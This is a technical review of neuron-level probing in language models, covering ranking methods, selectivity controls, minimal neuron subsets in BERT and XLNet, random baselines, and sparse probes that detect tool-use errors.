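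On the other hand, a Gaussian probe can use patterns that a linear probe can't. Suppose a neuron is close to 0 for singular nouns and, equally often, close to 1 or −1 for plural nouns. The two means are the same and no single cutoff separates the classes, but a Gaussian probe can use the difference in variance.

### Training one probe on many subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, keep the greedy search but drop the Gaussian assumption. They train a single linear probe to work reasonably well with any subset of neurons. Formally, the subset *C* is a latent (unobserved) variable, and the probe's prediction is an average over all subsets:

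> *P*(*v* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) *P<sub>θ</sub>*(*v* | *h<sub>C</sub>*)

The sum has too many terms to compute, so the method samples subsets during training. At each step it draws five subsets, sets all neurons outside each subset to zero, and adjusts the weights *θ* to improve the predictions. It also adjusts how likely each neuron is to appear in later draws, and an extra term in the objective rewards variety. After training, the greedy search evaluates every candidate subset with the same weights.

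Poisson sampling, the simpler version, includes each neuron in a subset independently. If each of 768 neurons is included with probability one half, nearly every subset contains between 340 and 430 neurons, so the probe is almost never trained on subsets of ten. Conditional Poisson sampling draws the subset's size first, with every size equally likely, and then chooses that many neurons.

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute in M-BERT. They drew 100 random subsets of neurons for each subset size, so the results below, given as average normalized mutual information, measure the quality of the probe rather than any ranking.

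| Neurons | Conditional Poisson | Linear probe trained on all neurons | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067.08 |

True mutual information is never negative. A negative estimate means the probe's probabilities were worse than using the overall frequency of each label, usually because the probe gave high probability to wrong labels. The Gaussian probe's results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten neurons, it did better than the conditional Poisson probe in half of the comparisons, and it tended to have higher accuracy throughout.

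A probe that shares one set of weights among all subsets is least reliable for small subsets, where it would be most useful. On six tasks, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for every subset, which took hours instead of minutes. With 50 neurons, the retrained probes reached 0.36 and the shared probe 0.21. With 500 neurons, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77.

In the greedy search, the conditional Poisson and Gaussian probes performed about equally well on small sets of neurons, but the conditional Poisson probe was far better on larger sets. The ordinary linear probe was also used with greedy search, so these results don't show how greedy search compares with ranking by weights.

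### Ranking by average activations

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that requires no probe, which they call Probeless. For each label *z*, they compute *q*(*z*), the average activation vector of all words with that label. The score of neuron *j* is the sum of the absolute differences between these averages over all pairs of labels:

> *r<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*z*,*z′*</sub> |*q<sub>j</sub>*(*z*) − *q<sub>j</sub>*(*z′*)|

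With two labels, this ranks neurons by the difference between two means. The only computation is averaging and sorting.

Researchers studying large models use mean differences to filter out most neurons before a slower search, as Gurnee and colleagues did with feed-forward neurons. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tests this filter for finding the best single input to a probe. Searching only the 512 inputs with the largest mean differences gave the same results as searching all of them. This supports using the filter to find single neurons, but doesn't show that it keeps the best combinations.

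A mean difference depends on the neuron's scale, since multiplying all its activations by ten multiplies its score by ten. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which compares original prose with AI-generated prose across 98,304 neurons, corrects for this by dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation within the two groups. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) includes a ranking by AUC, the probability that a random example from one class has a higher activation than a random example from the other. AUC doesn't depend on scale. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither class tends to have higher activations, and the method keeps only neurons above 0.7 or below 0.3. These scores assess each neuron separately, so they can't be used to detect duplicates.

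### An example with three neurons

Suppose two classes are equally common. Within each class, the activations of neurons A, B and C are normally distributed with variance 1. Their means differ between the classes by 2.0, 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. Within each class, A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C is independent of both.

In this situation, the weights of the best linear probe are the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by the vector of mean differences. For A and B, this gives

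> *w<sub>A</sub>* = (2.0 − 0.8 × 1.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1.56
>
> *w<sub>B</sub>* = (1.8 − 0.8 × 2.0) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.56

Because C is independent, its weight is just its mean difference, 1.4.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Rank | Probe weight | Rank | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 1.56 | 1 | 84.1% |
| B | 1.8 | 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 81.6% |
| C | 1.4 | 3 | 1.40 | 2 | 75.8% |

The top two neurons by mean difference are A and B. A new probe trained on them is right 84.5% of the time, hardly better than with A alone, because B adds little to A even though it is the second most informative neuron by itself. Using the top two by weight, A and C, raises accuracy to 88.9%.

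Ranking by weight doesn't always give the better subset. If B were an exact copy of A, a probe with an L2 penalty would split A's weight of about 2.0 equally between them, giving each about 1.0. C would then rank first, although it is the least informative of the three. Even without a penalty, a neuron's weight reflects what it contributes when every other neuron is available, so a neuron that only cancels noise in the others can have the largest weight despite being useless by itself.

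### Selectivity

One way to compare ranking methods is to train a probe on the top neurons from each list and see which probe scores highest. But a probe can also score well by memorizing which words have which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check mentioned earlier to measure this memorization.

The control task uses the same set of labels as the real one, but each word type gets one random label, which it keeps in every sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might always be labeled a preposition and "run" a determiner. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

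Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on a layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based model that preceded BERT:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly any labels. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels.

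Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a probe can learn random labels more easily if the activations make each word's identity easy to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.5% on the control task. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other results pointed to the opposite.

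The control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

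### Separating the probe from the ranking

Earlier studies usually evaluated each ranking with the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a good probe can get high accuracy from badly chosen neurons. They separated the two by testing every ranking with every probe.

The experiments used M-BERT, nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes, and layers 2, 7 and 12. Only 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer were available, because not every attribute exists in every language. The experiments paired two probes, linear and Gaussian, with seven neuron rankings: the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and one random order. For each of the 14 pairings, probes were trained on up to 150 of a layer's 768 neurons.

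In slightly under half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope, whichever probe they used. In the other cases, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. In some, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe was with the top neurons from its own ranking. In others, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian probe.

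Evaluating each ranking only with its own probe would have made the Gaussian ranking look better in the first group of cases and worse in the second, regardless of which neurons it selected. Antverg and Belinkov explain the two groups differently. The Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe in every case once it had enough neurons, so memorization probably accounts for part of its advantage in the first group. Memorization helps most in part-of-speech tagging, where many tokens are common function words, and most of the part-of-speech cases were in the first group. In the second group, few or none of the informative neurons had a Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

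The rankings carried some information. For a fixed probe, the original order was significantly better than a random order, which was significantly better than the reversed order.

Comparing rankings with the same probe is fairer. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking eventually became better as the number of neurons increased. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both, but it did better than both when Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected neurons inside the model, an experiment covered in a later section.

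They attribute the reversal to the limits of greedy search, which considers a shrinking share of the possible subsets as the set grows, and to informative neurons that the Gaussian probe models badly. The three-neuron example suggests another reason. Greedy search scores each neuron by what it adds to those already selected, whereas a probe's weights reflect what a neuron adds to all 767 others. Ranking by weights therefore works poorly when the final probe receives only ten neurons, but becomes more suitable as the subset grows.

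### Do different methods choose the same neurons?

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) score each ranking method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of other methods, rather than by probe accuracy. They assume that a neuron is more likely to be important if several methods select it.

Three of the six methods tested on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe trained with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both. The others are the Gaussian ranking, a version of Probeless, and IoU, which measures how much the words that strongly activate a neuron overlap with the words that have the label. The table shows each method's average Jaccard similarity with the others for part-of-speech labels in BERT, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

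| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Weights, L1 and L2 | 0.258 |
| Weights, L1 only | 0.240 |
| Weights, L2 only | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random order | 0.021 |

Only the most similar pairs of methods, such as Probeless and the weights with both penalties (66%), shared over 60% of their top neurons, although the paper's abstract states this overlap for the methods in general. The weights with only an L2 penalty shared at most 29% with any other method.

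Agreement between methods is also a questionable measure of their quality. Half of the six methods are variants of the same linear probe, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can distort the vote. Good methods can also disagree when neurons duplicate each other. If five neurons carry the same information, two methods can each choose a different one and be equally right. A greedy search avoids choosing all five, so it will tend to disagree with methods that score each neuron separately. The Gaussian ranking's low score is therefore compatible with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that it was the best choice for small sets.

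Correlations between neurons may also explain a difference between layers. The ranking by weights with both penalties agreed much less with the other methods in BERT's layer 12 than in layer 6. Its score on a second, rank-sensitive measure fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while Probeless's score fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to highly correlated neurons in the last layer, which affect a probe's weights but not a difference between means.

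*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares ranking neurons by mean differences with ranking them by the weights of an L1-penalized probe, using concepts that tend to occur together. The weights did better for very small sets, but mean differences generally did better once sets reached somewhere between five and ten neurons. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, mean differences usually did worse, and the ranking by weights became relatively better as sets grew. A stronger L1 penalty in the 2025 paper could explain this difference, because once most weights are close to zero, their order contains little information beyond the first few neurons. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so neither result justifies a general rule about which ranking to use at a given size.

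Shilov and colleagues use no probe in their evaluation. They compare eight methods for scoring feed-forward neurons, some based on gradients and others only on activations, by applying the same interventions and thresholds to the groups of neurons each method produces.

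## How is a small sufficient subset found, and how small is it?

A ranking puts neurons in order of relevance but leaves open how many of them a probe needs. Dalvi and colleagues answered this by training a series of probes on longer and longer stretches from the top of the list:

1. Train a probe on all 9,984 layer-output neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons by that probe's weights.
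3. Train a new probe on the top *k* neurons, starting with a small *k*.
4. Increase *k* until the new probe reaches 97% of the accuracy from step 1.

This takes one new probe for each set size, rather than one for each possible subset. Every size Dalvi and colleagues report is a multiple of ten. If they tested sizes in steps of ten, they needed only 75 probes to find their largest set.

The search takes little compute because it tests only the top k neurons in the ranking, for different values of k. In the four-neuron example from the first section, neuron B duplicates A, C carries different information, and D is useless. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, the search reaches full accuracy only with three neurons, although A and C would be enough. The ranking by weights also does poorly on small sets, as Antverg and Belinkov found, so a better search would probably find smaller subsets than the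 ones below.

More thorough searches have to start with fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues gave their optimization algorithm only the 50 feed-forward neurons in each layer whose mean activations differed most between classes, and stopped it after 60 seconds. For their methods that needed less computation, they kept the top 1,024 neurons in a layer, which sometimes had more than 10,000.

### Subset sizes in BERT and XLNet

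The table shows how many neurons Dalvi and colleagues selected for each task. The accuracy columns give the score with all neurons, then with the subset.

| Task | BERT neurons | BERT accuracy | XLNet neurons | XLNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 290 | 95.7% → 94.3% | 280 | 96.1% → 95.6% |
| Semantic tagging | 330 | 92.2% → 90.8% | 290 | 92.2% → 91.1% |
| CCG supertagging | 330 | 89.9% → 88.7% | 690 | 90.2% → 89.8% |
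| Chunking | 750 | 94.4% → 93.8% | 660 | 94.1% → 93.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 30 | 90.6% → 88.4% | 70 | 92.9% → 91.3% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 190 | 86.3% → 85.0% | 170 | 85.8% → 85.0% |
| MNLI (inference) | 30 | 81.7% → 81.8% | 90 | 79.0% → 77.9% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 40 | 90.3% → 89.1% | 20 | 88.3% → 88.5% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 10 | 91.2% → 90.8% | 20 | 87.4% → 88.0% |
| RTE (inference) | 320 | 69.7% → 68.6% | 400 | 70.4% → 71.1% |
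| STS-B (similarity) | 290 | 89.6% → 88.3% | 300 | 88.9% → 86.6% |

The largest set, BERT's 750 neurons for chunking, is 7.5% of the total, which is the basis for the paper's claim that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any given task. The smallest set, ten neurons for QQP, is 0.1%.

Twenty of the 22 subsets keep more than 98% of full-set accuracy, although the rule requires only 97%, and BERT's chunking subset keeps 99.4%. A search that stopped at the first probe to reach 97% should have ended closer to 97%. Part of the margin may arise because Dalvi and colleagues chose the sizes on one portion of the data and measured accuracy on another. Even smaller subsets might meet the 97% standard on some tasks.

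The smaller datasets have too few test examples to determine precisely how many neurons are needed. The RTE test set has 277 examples, so each one changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points. BERT's subset of 320 neurons got about three fewer examples right than the full set, and XLNet's subset of 400 got about two more right. The 97% rule allows a loss of about six examples. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, or nearly eight examples, so the difference between passing and failing could easily be due to chance.

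### Full-set accuracy is not a ceiling

The 97% rule takes the full-set probe as the best a linear probe can do, but a probe trained on a single layer often does better. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer, BERT's layer 6 reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 95.2% for all thirteen layers together. Each of layers 2 to 11 beat the combined layers on this task. Across both models and all eleven tasks, the best single layer beat the full set in 16 of 22 cases, matched it in three and did worse in three.

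The full set can't contain less information than one of its layers. A linear probe on all 9,984 neurons could match the layer 6 probe exactly by giving the other 9,216 neurons a weight of zero, but training doesn't find those weights. Overfitting is one likely cause, since the probe has thirteen times as many weights to fit to the same 150,000 tokens. Dalvi and colleagues also trained every probe with the same learning rate, the same penalties and ten passes through the data, and these settings may have suited smaller inputs better. Training accuracy would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it would be high for a probe that overfits and low for one that has trained too little.

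Full-set accuracy also varies between experiments. For BERT on part-of-speech tagging, it was 95.7% in the experiments on clustering and neuron selection but 95.2% in those on layers. This half-point gap is more than a third of the 1.4 points that the probe lost when Dalvi and colleagues cut its input to 290 neurons.

When the full-set probe is weak, a subset needs less accuracy to qualify, so its neuron count can depend on how well that probe happened to train. Eighteen of the 22 subsets still qualify if each must reach 97% of the best score by any probe in the layer experiments, whether that probe used one layer or all of them. The exceptions are BERT's subset for CCG supertagging and XLNet's for SST-2, MNLI and MRPC, though the MRPC subset misses by less than a tenth of a point. This standard is slightly too strict, because the best of thirteen layers scores highest partly by luck.

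### Do more complex tasks need more neurons?

Dalvi and colleagues write that subset size correlates with task complexity. They describe CCG supertagging and chunking as the more complex word-level tasks. Averaged over the two models, CCG supertagging needs 510 neurons and chunking needs 705, compared with 285 for part-of-speech tagging and 310 for semantic tagging.

The average obscures a mismatch between task complexity and neuron count in BERT. CCG supertagging needs 330 neurons, the same number as semantic tagging and fewer than half as many as chunking. Yet CCG is far more complex by label count, with 1,272 labels to chunking's 22. Measuring complexity by full-set accuracy doesn't remove the mismatch, since BERT's probe scores lowest of the four tasks on CCG (89.9%) and second highest on chunking (94.4%).

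The depth at which each task becomes readable gives some independent support for Dalvi and colleagues' grouping. In BERT, a probe on layer 2 comes within 1% of full-set accuracy on part-of-speech and semantic tagging, while CCG and chunking need layer 4. In XLNet, the layers are 1 and 2. Both CCG and chunking depend on how a word relates to its neighbours, and the model needs some depth to compute that. But depth doesn't explain why BERT's probe needs 420 more neurons for chunking than for CCG.

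The full-set probe's low score probably explains part of the gap. BERT's full-set probe reached only about 90% on CCG, whereas layer 7 alone reached 91.9%. A subset would need 89.1% to keep 97% of the layer 7 score, and the 330 neurons reached 88.7%. The search may therefore have stopped early on CCG because its target was based on the lower full-set score. On chunking, by contrast, the search went further than it had to, with 750 neurons reaching 93.8% when the rule required only 91.6%.

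The number of neurons also doesn't fully measure how much a probe uses, because the probe has a separate weight for each pair of neuron and label. BERT's CCG probe has 419,760 weights (330 neurons × 1,272 labels), about 25 times as many as the chunking probe, which has 16,500 (750 neurons × 22 labels). With many labels, a probe can combine the same neurons in many ways. There are only four word-level tasks, and two of them switch order in XLNet, so the results don't establish a relationship between task complexity and subset size.

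### Why the sentence-level subsets are so small

Dalvi and colleagues were more struck by the difference between word-level and sentence-level tasks. They suggest that word-level tasks need more neurons because the model has to store knowledge about every word, while for sentence-level tasks it condenses its input into a few high-level features.

Their experiments can't test this explanation, because only the sentence-level activations come from fine-tuned models.

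Fine-tuning could shrink the subsets by making many neurons differ between the classes. In a two-label task, the classifier on top of the model picks the label with the higher score, so its decision depends on one weighted sum of the final [CLS] activations. Training pushes the two classes apart along that sum, and many neurons contribute to it.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this could affect the count. Suppose that each neuron's activations are normally distributed within each class, that the neurons vary independently, and that the class means differ by *d* standard deviations in every neuron. The best linear probe on *k* neurons then has accuracy Φ(*d*√*k* / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d* is 0.27, a probe needs 100 neurons to reach 91% accuracy. If fine-tuning raises *d* to 0.85, it needs only ten. Under these assumptions, roughly tripling the separation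 cuts the required number tenfold without removing any information from the other neurons. Real [CLS] neurons aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.

If this is what happened, tasks with more training data should need fewer neurons, because fine-tuning has more opportunity to reshape the model. The published counts fit this:

| Task | Training examples | BERT neurons | XLNet neurons |
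|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |

In both models, the three tasks with fewer than 6,000 examples need between 170 and 400 neurons, and the four with more than 67,000 need between 10 and 90. However, Dalvi and colleagues used the same examples to train the probes and rank the neurons. A ranking based on 2,490 examples is noisier than one based on 392,702, and a noisy ranking puts useful neurons further down the list. This could also explain why the tasks with fewer examples need more neurons.

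The ten QQP neurons are not trivial under either explanation, since they reach 90.8% accuracy and always giving the more common answer would reach 63.2%. It is unclear whether pretraining or fine-tuning makes so few neurons enough. Running the same search on sentence-level activations from a model without fine-tuning, or on word-level activations from a model fine-tuned for tagging, could show which is responsible.

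### Selecting layers, then neurons

A probe that uses 290 neurons from all thirteen layers still requires running the whole model. Dalvi and colleagues therefore designed a three-step procedure that first limits the number of layers:

1. Find the lowest layer that is enough to stay within 1% of full-set accuracy, and keep the activations of that layer and every layer below it.
2. Cluster the remaining neurons by correlation and keep one from each cluster.
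3. Rank the survivors and search for the smallest adequate set from the top of the ranking, again allowing a loss of 1%.

For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the full-set probe scored 95.2%, so a layer had to reach 94.2%. The embedding layer reached 89.6%, layer 1 reached 93.1% and layer 2 reached 95.3%. Keeping layer 2 and everything below it left 3 × 768 = 2,304 neurons. The model no longer had to run layers 3 to 12, which cut the number of parameters needed from 110 million to 37 million. A probe on the 2,304 neurons scored 94.8%, slightly less than layer 2 alone. Clustering and selection then reduced the input to 300 neurons, and the probe scored 93.9%.

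The procedure doesn't always choose the layer you would expect from the single-layer scores. On CCG supertagging, BERT's layer 4 reached 89.6%, above the required 89.2%, but the procedure kept all eight layers up to layer 7. Dalvi and colleagues may have applied the requirement to the combined layers, since these eight scored exactly 89.2% together, although layer 7 alone scored 91.9%. Selecting 400 neurons from the eight layers raised accuracy to 90.2%.

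The table gives results for every task. Layers include the embedding layer, so the maximum is 13. "Kept" is final accuracy as a share of full-set accuracy.

| Task | BERT layers | BERT neurons | BERT kept | XLNet layers | XLNet neurons | XLNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 3 | 300 | 98.6% | 2 | 300 | 99.7% |
| Semantic tagging | 3 | 400 | 97.9% | 2 | 400 | 99.4% |
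| CCG supertagging | 8 | 400 | 100.1% | 3 | 300 | 98.6% |
| Chunking | 7 | 600 | 99.0% | 3 | 600 | 97.5% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 30 | 96.0% | 6 | 50 | 94.7% |
| MRPC | 12 | 100 | 100.3% | 9 | 100 | 102.9% |
| MNLI | 12 | 30 | 99.5% | 8 | 50 | 99.4% |
| QNLI | 12 | 10 | 98.8% | 8 | 200 | 99.5% |
| QQP | 12 | 20 | 98.6% | 6 | 100 | 101.8% |
| RTE | 13 | 30 | 94.8% | 11 | 100 | 97.0% |
| STS-B | 12 | 400 | 98.8% | 9 | 400 | 98.1% |

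Dalvi and colleagues say the procedure maintains 97% of performance with at most 10% of the neurons. The accuracy claim holds on average but fails for SST-2 in both models and for RTE in BERT. On SST-2, most of the loss comes from the choice of layers. Keeping only six layers lowered XLNet's accuracy from 92.4% to 88.2%, and then selecting 50 neurons lowered it by another 0.7 points.

Dalvi and colleagues swapped the two main column headings in their summary table of these results. The columns headed "Sequence Classification", their term for sentence-level tasks, show BERT using 5.3 layers and 425 neurons, which are the averages for the four word-level tasks in the table above. The columns headed "Sequence Labeling" show 11.6 layers and 90 neurons, which are the sentence-level averages. With the headings corrected, the table matches the paper's text, which says that word-level tasks need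 fewer layers but more neurons than sentence-level tasks.

The three-step procedure reduces the number of layers more than the number of neurons. On BERT's word-level tasks, the average subset has 425 neurons with either selection from all layers or the full procedure, but individual counts differ greatly. For XLNet on QNLI, searching all layers found 20 neurons with 88.5% accuracy, while the three-step procedure found 200 with 88.3%. Accuracy hardly depends on the number of neurons in this range, so a small change in the method can alter the count tenfold.

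### How much time this saves

Skipping layers made feature extraction on word-level tasks an average of 2.8 times faster for BERT and 6.2 times faster for XLNet. On sentence-level tasks, the average speed-ups were only 1.1 and 1.6 times. The captions of two charts in the paper's appendix instead attribute the larger speed-ups to sentence-level tasks, but the number of layers used supports the text. BERT ran an average of 4.25 of its 12 transformer layers for word-level tasks and 10.6 for sentence-level tasks. If running time depended only on the number of layers, BERT's speed-ups would be 2.8 and 1.1, which match the figures in the text.

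Selecting neurons speeds up only the classifier. The reduction from 50 to 10 seconds mentioned earlier is for ten rounds of training on an ordinary processor. Finding the subset takes extra computation, because one must extract the activations, train a probe for every layer, cluster the neurons, rank them and train the series of probes. This extra work is worthwhile if the classifier will run many times.

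The practical case for neuron selection is weaker for sentence-level tasks. Fine-tuning already produces a classifier that reads only the 768 [CLS] values of the last layer, so nobody would need to deploy the 9,984-input probe that selection reduces to 30 inputs.

The large number of layers that these tasks seem to need is partly a product of fine-tuning. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed layers first and fine-tuned the shortened model afterwards. Removing the top six of BERT's twelve layers lowered its average score on the same seven tasks by 2.9 points, and XLNet lost 1.8. In the 2020 redundancy study, which fine-tuned the complete BERT model, a probe on layer 6 was on average 6.3 points worse than one on layer 12. The first six layers can evidently learn these tasks better than that probe suggests, but fine-tuning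 requires less of them when the classifier sits on top of all twelve. Sajjad and colleagues also found that some tasks needed as few as three layers to stay within 1% of the complete model.

### A sparse detector for tool-use errors

The full-set probe is more likely to overfit when there are more neurons and fewer labelled examples, as is common in work on larger models. In a recent example, *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds probes to detect when a language model is about to call an external tool, such as a search engine, unnecessarily or fail to call one it needs.

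They probe feed-forward neurons, scoring each by the average length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They combine the top 3% of neurons by this score on examples where the model failed with the top 3% on examples where it succeeded. They then use logistic regression with an L1 penalty to select from these thousands of candidates.

Ke and colleagues compared this approach with an earlier, dense probe that reads the residual stream at every layer. Both probes used activations from Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to predict whether a prompt requires a tool. Both were trained on the same 900 prompts and evaluated on the same 2,250 test prompts. The sparse probe had 151 inputs with nonzero weights and reached an AUROC (the AUC score from the previous section, applied to the probe's output) of 0.934. The dense probe had 94,720 inputs and reached 0.880. When Ke and colleagues changed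 the format of the prompts, the sparse probe reached 0.937 and the dense probe 0.868.

The dense probe separated its training prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, but lost much of that ability on new prompts. This is typical of a linear probe with far more weights than examples. Unless the 900 activation vectors are linearly dependent, a probe with 94,720 weights can reproduce any assignment of two labels to them, even a random one, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Many sets of weights fit equally well, and the penalty on large weights determines which one training selects. With 151 fixed inputs, a linear probe can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible assignments. The L1 probe can reproduce more than that because its inputs are also selected during training, but it still generalized better than the dense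 probe to the held-out prompts.

The comparison doesn't prove that 151 neurons are better than the larger set they came from. The sparse probe reads feed-forward neurons and the dense probe reads the residual stream, so the kind of activation differs as well as the number. Ke and colleagues also tuned their own probe's penalty strength but ran the dense probe with its published settings, and a stronger penalty might have reduced the dense probe's overfitting.

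Ke and colleagues also compared larger and smaller sets of the same kind of neuron. For detecting missed tool calls in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe with 16,587 candidate neurons had an AUROC of 0.895, and one restricted to the 43 top-scoring candidates had 0.972. In Gemma-3-4B, the same restriction reduced AUROC from 0.927 to 0.811. On another task, detecting tool calls with incorrect arguments, it reduced performance in all six models. A smaller set can therefore correct for overfitting, but it can also remove information the probe needs, and finding out which effect is larger requires testing on held-out data.

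Ke and colleagues searched all feed-forward neurons for the smallest workable set and needed one or two neurons for missed calls, 2 to 16 for unnecessary calls and about 128 for incorrect arguments. This order resembles the difference between BERT's fine-tuned and pretrained tasks. For missed and unnecessary calls, the label is the model's own next action, which it is about to produce when the probe reads its activations. Whether an argument is correct depends on a reference answer, and producing the output doesn't require the model to compute that label in the same way.

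The data for missed and unnecessary calls were also easier to separate than ordinary prompts would be, because Ke and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt and kept only prompts on which the model failed every time or never failed. For unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B, this removed 103 of the 829 training prompts. The model failed on some but not all of its responses to the excluded prompts, so a detector for everyday use might need more neurons than reported here.

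## Would a random subset of the same size do as well?

A part-of-speech probe on BERT needs only the 290 top-ranked neurons to preserve its accuracy, but this is evidence for the ranking only if most other sets of 290 neurons would do worse. A random baseline tests this by training a new probe on each of several random sets of 290 neurons and averaging their accuracy. If the average matches the accuracy of the selected set, the ranking has added nothing, and so few neurons are enough because of the model and the task.

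Dalvi and colleagues report no random baseline for their clustered or ranked sets. Their single-layer probes are a partial substitute, since each layer is a set of 768 neurons that wasn't selected by clustering. At *c* = 0.7, clustering kept between 789 and 2,315 of BERT's neurons, depending on the task. Layer 6 alone matches or beats the clustered set on all four word-level tasks, and layer 12 does so on six of the seven sentence-level tasks. The exception is RTE, where layer 12 reaches 66.1% and the clustered set 69.0%.

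This comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering. Layer 6 is among the best layers for the word-level tasks, which one learns only by testing all of them, and a random draw from the whole network would mix good layers with bad ones. (Layer 12 is the obvious choice for sentence-level tasks without any testing, because fine-tuning attaches its classifier there.)

At the loosest threshold, random subsets would probably do better than clustering on the sentence-level tasks. Clustering kept 778 neurons for SST-2 at *c* = 0.9, but probably only ten of them vary from text to text. A random subset of 778 would contain about 718 that vary.

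### A hundred neurons without a duplicate

Random subsets can work well even when no neuron resembles any other. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and a probe has to distinguish two equally common classes. Within each class, every neuron's activation is normally distributed with variance 1, independently of the other neurons. The class means differ by one standard deviation in every neuron.

The best linear probe adds up the activations of its neurons. With *d* = 1, the formula from the previous section gives a probe on *k* neurons an accuracy of Φ(√*k*/2).

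| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% |
| 10 | 94.3% |
| 14 | 96.9% |
| 15 | 97.4% |
| 25 | 99.4% |
| 100 | over 99.99% |

Any set of 15 neurons therefore meets the 97% standard, but no set of 14 does. All of the about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> sets of 15 are equally good. A ranking method would still put the neurons in order, because chance differences in the training data give them slightly different weights. Its top 15 would seem special unless someone also tested other sets of 15.

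Clustering at *c* = 0.7 would keep all 100 neurons. The class shifts every neuron up or down by half a unit, which adds 0.25 to each neuron's variance and gives each pair of neurons a covariance of 0.25. Each pair therefore has a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and a distance of 0.8, which is too large to merge at a threshold of 0.7. Any threshold above 0.8 would merge all the neurons and keep only one, which gives 69.1% accuracy.

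So a probe can do without 85 of the 100 neurons, although none is a copy of another. Each neuron is a separate noisy reading of the same label, and fifteen readings average out most of the noise. In such a layer, the size of the sufficient subset depends on how strong each reading is, and finding a small one is no reason to treat any particular neuron as special.

### Random subsets in image models

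The most systematic test of random subsets comes from computer vision. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 study of BERT and XLNet as the closest earlier work. It differs from that study by using a single layer instead of all layers and by drawing neurons at random instead of selecting them.

They analyzed 30 pretrained image models, including convolutional networks such as ResNet50 and two versions of the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a transformer to patches of an image. For each model, they recorded the penultimate layer, the vector that the network's classifier takes as input. They then trained linear probes on four other image datasets: CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object), CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object), Flowers (102 kinds of flower), and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds). For each subset size, they drew five random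 sets of neurons.

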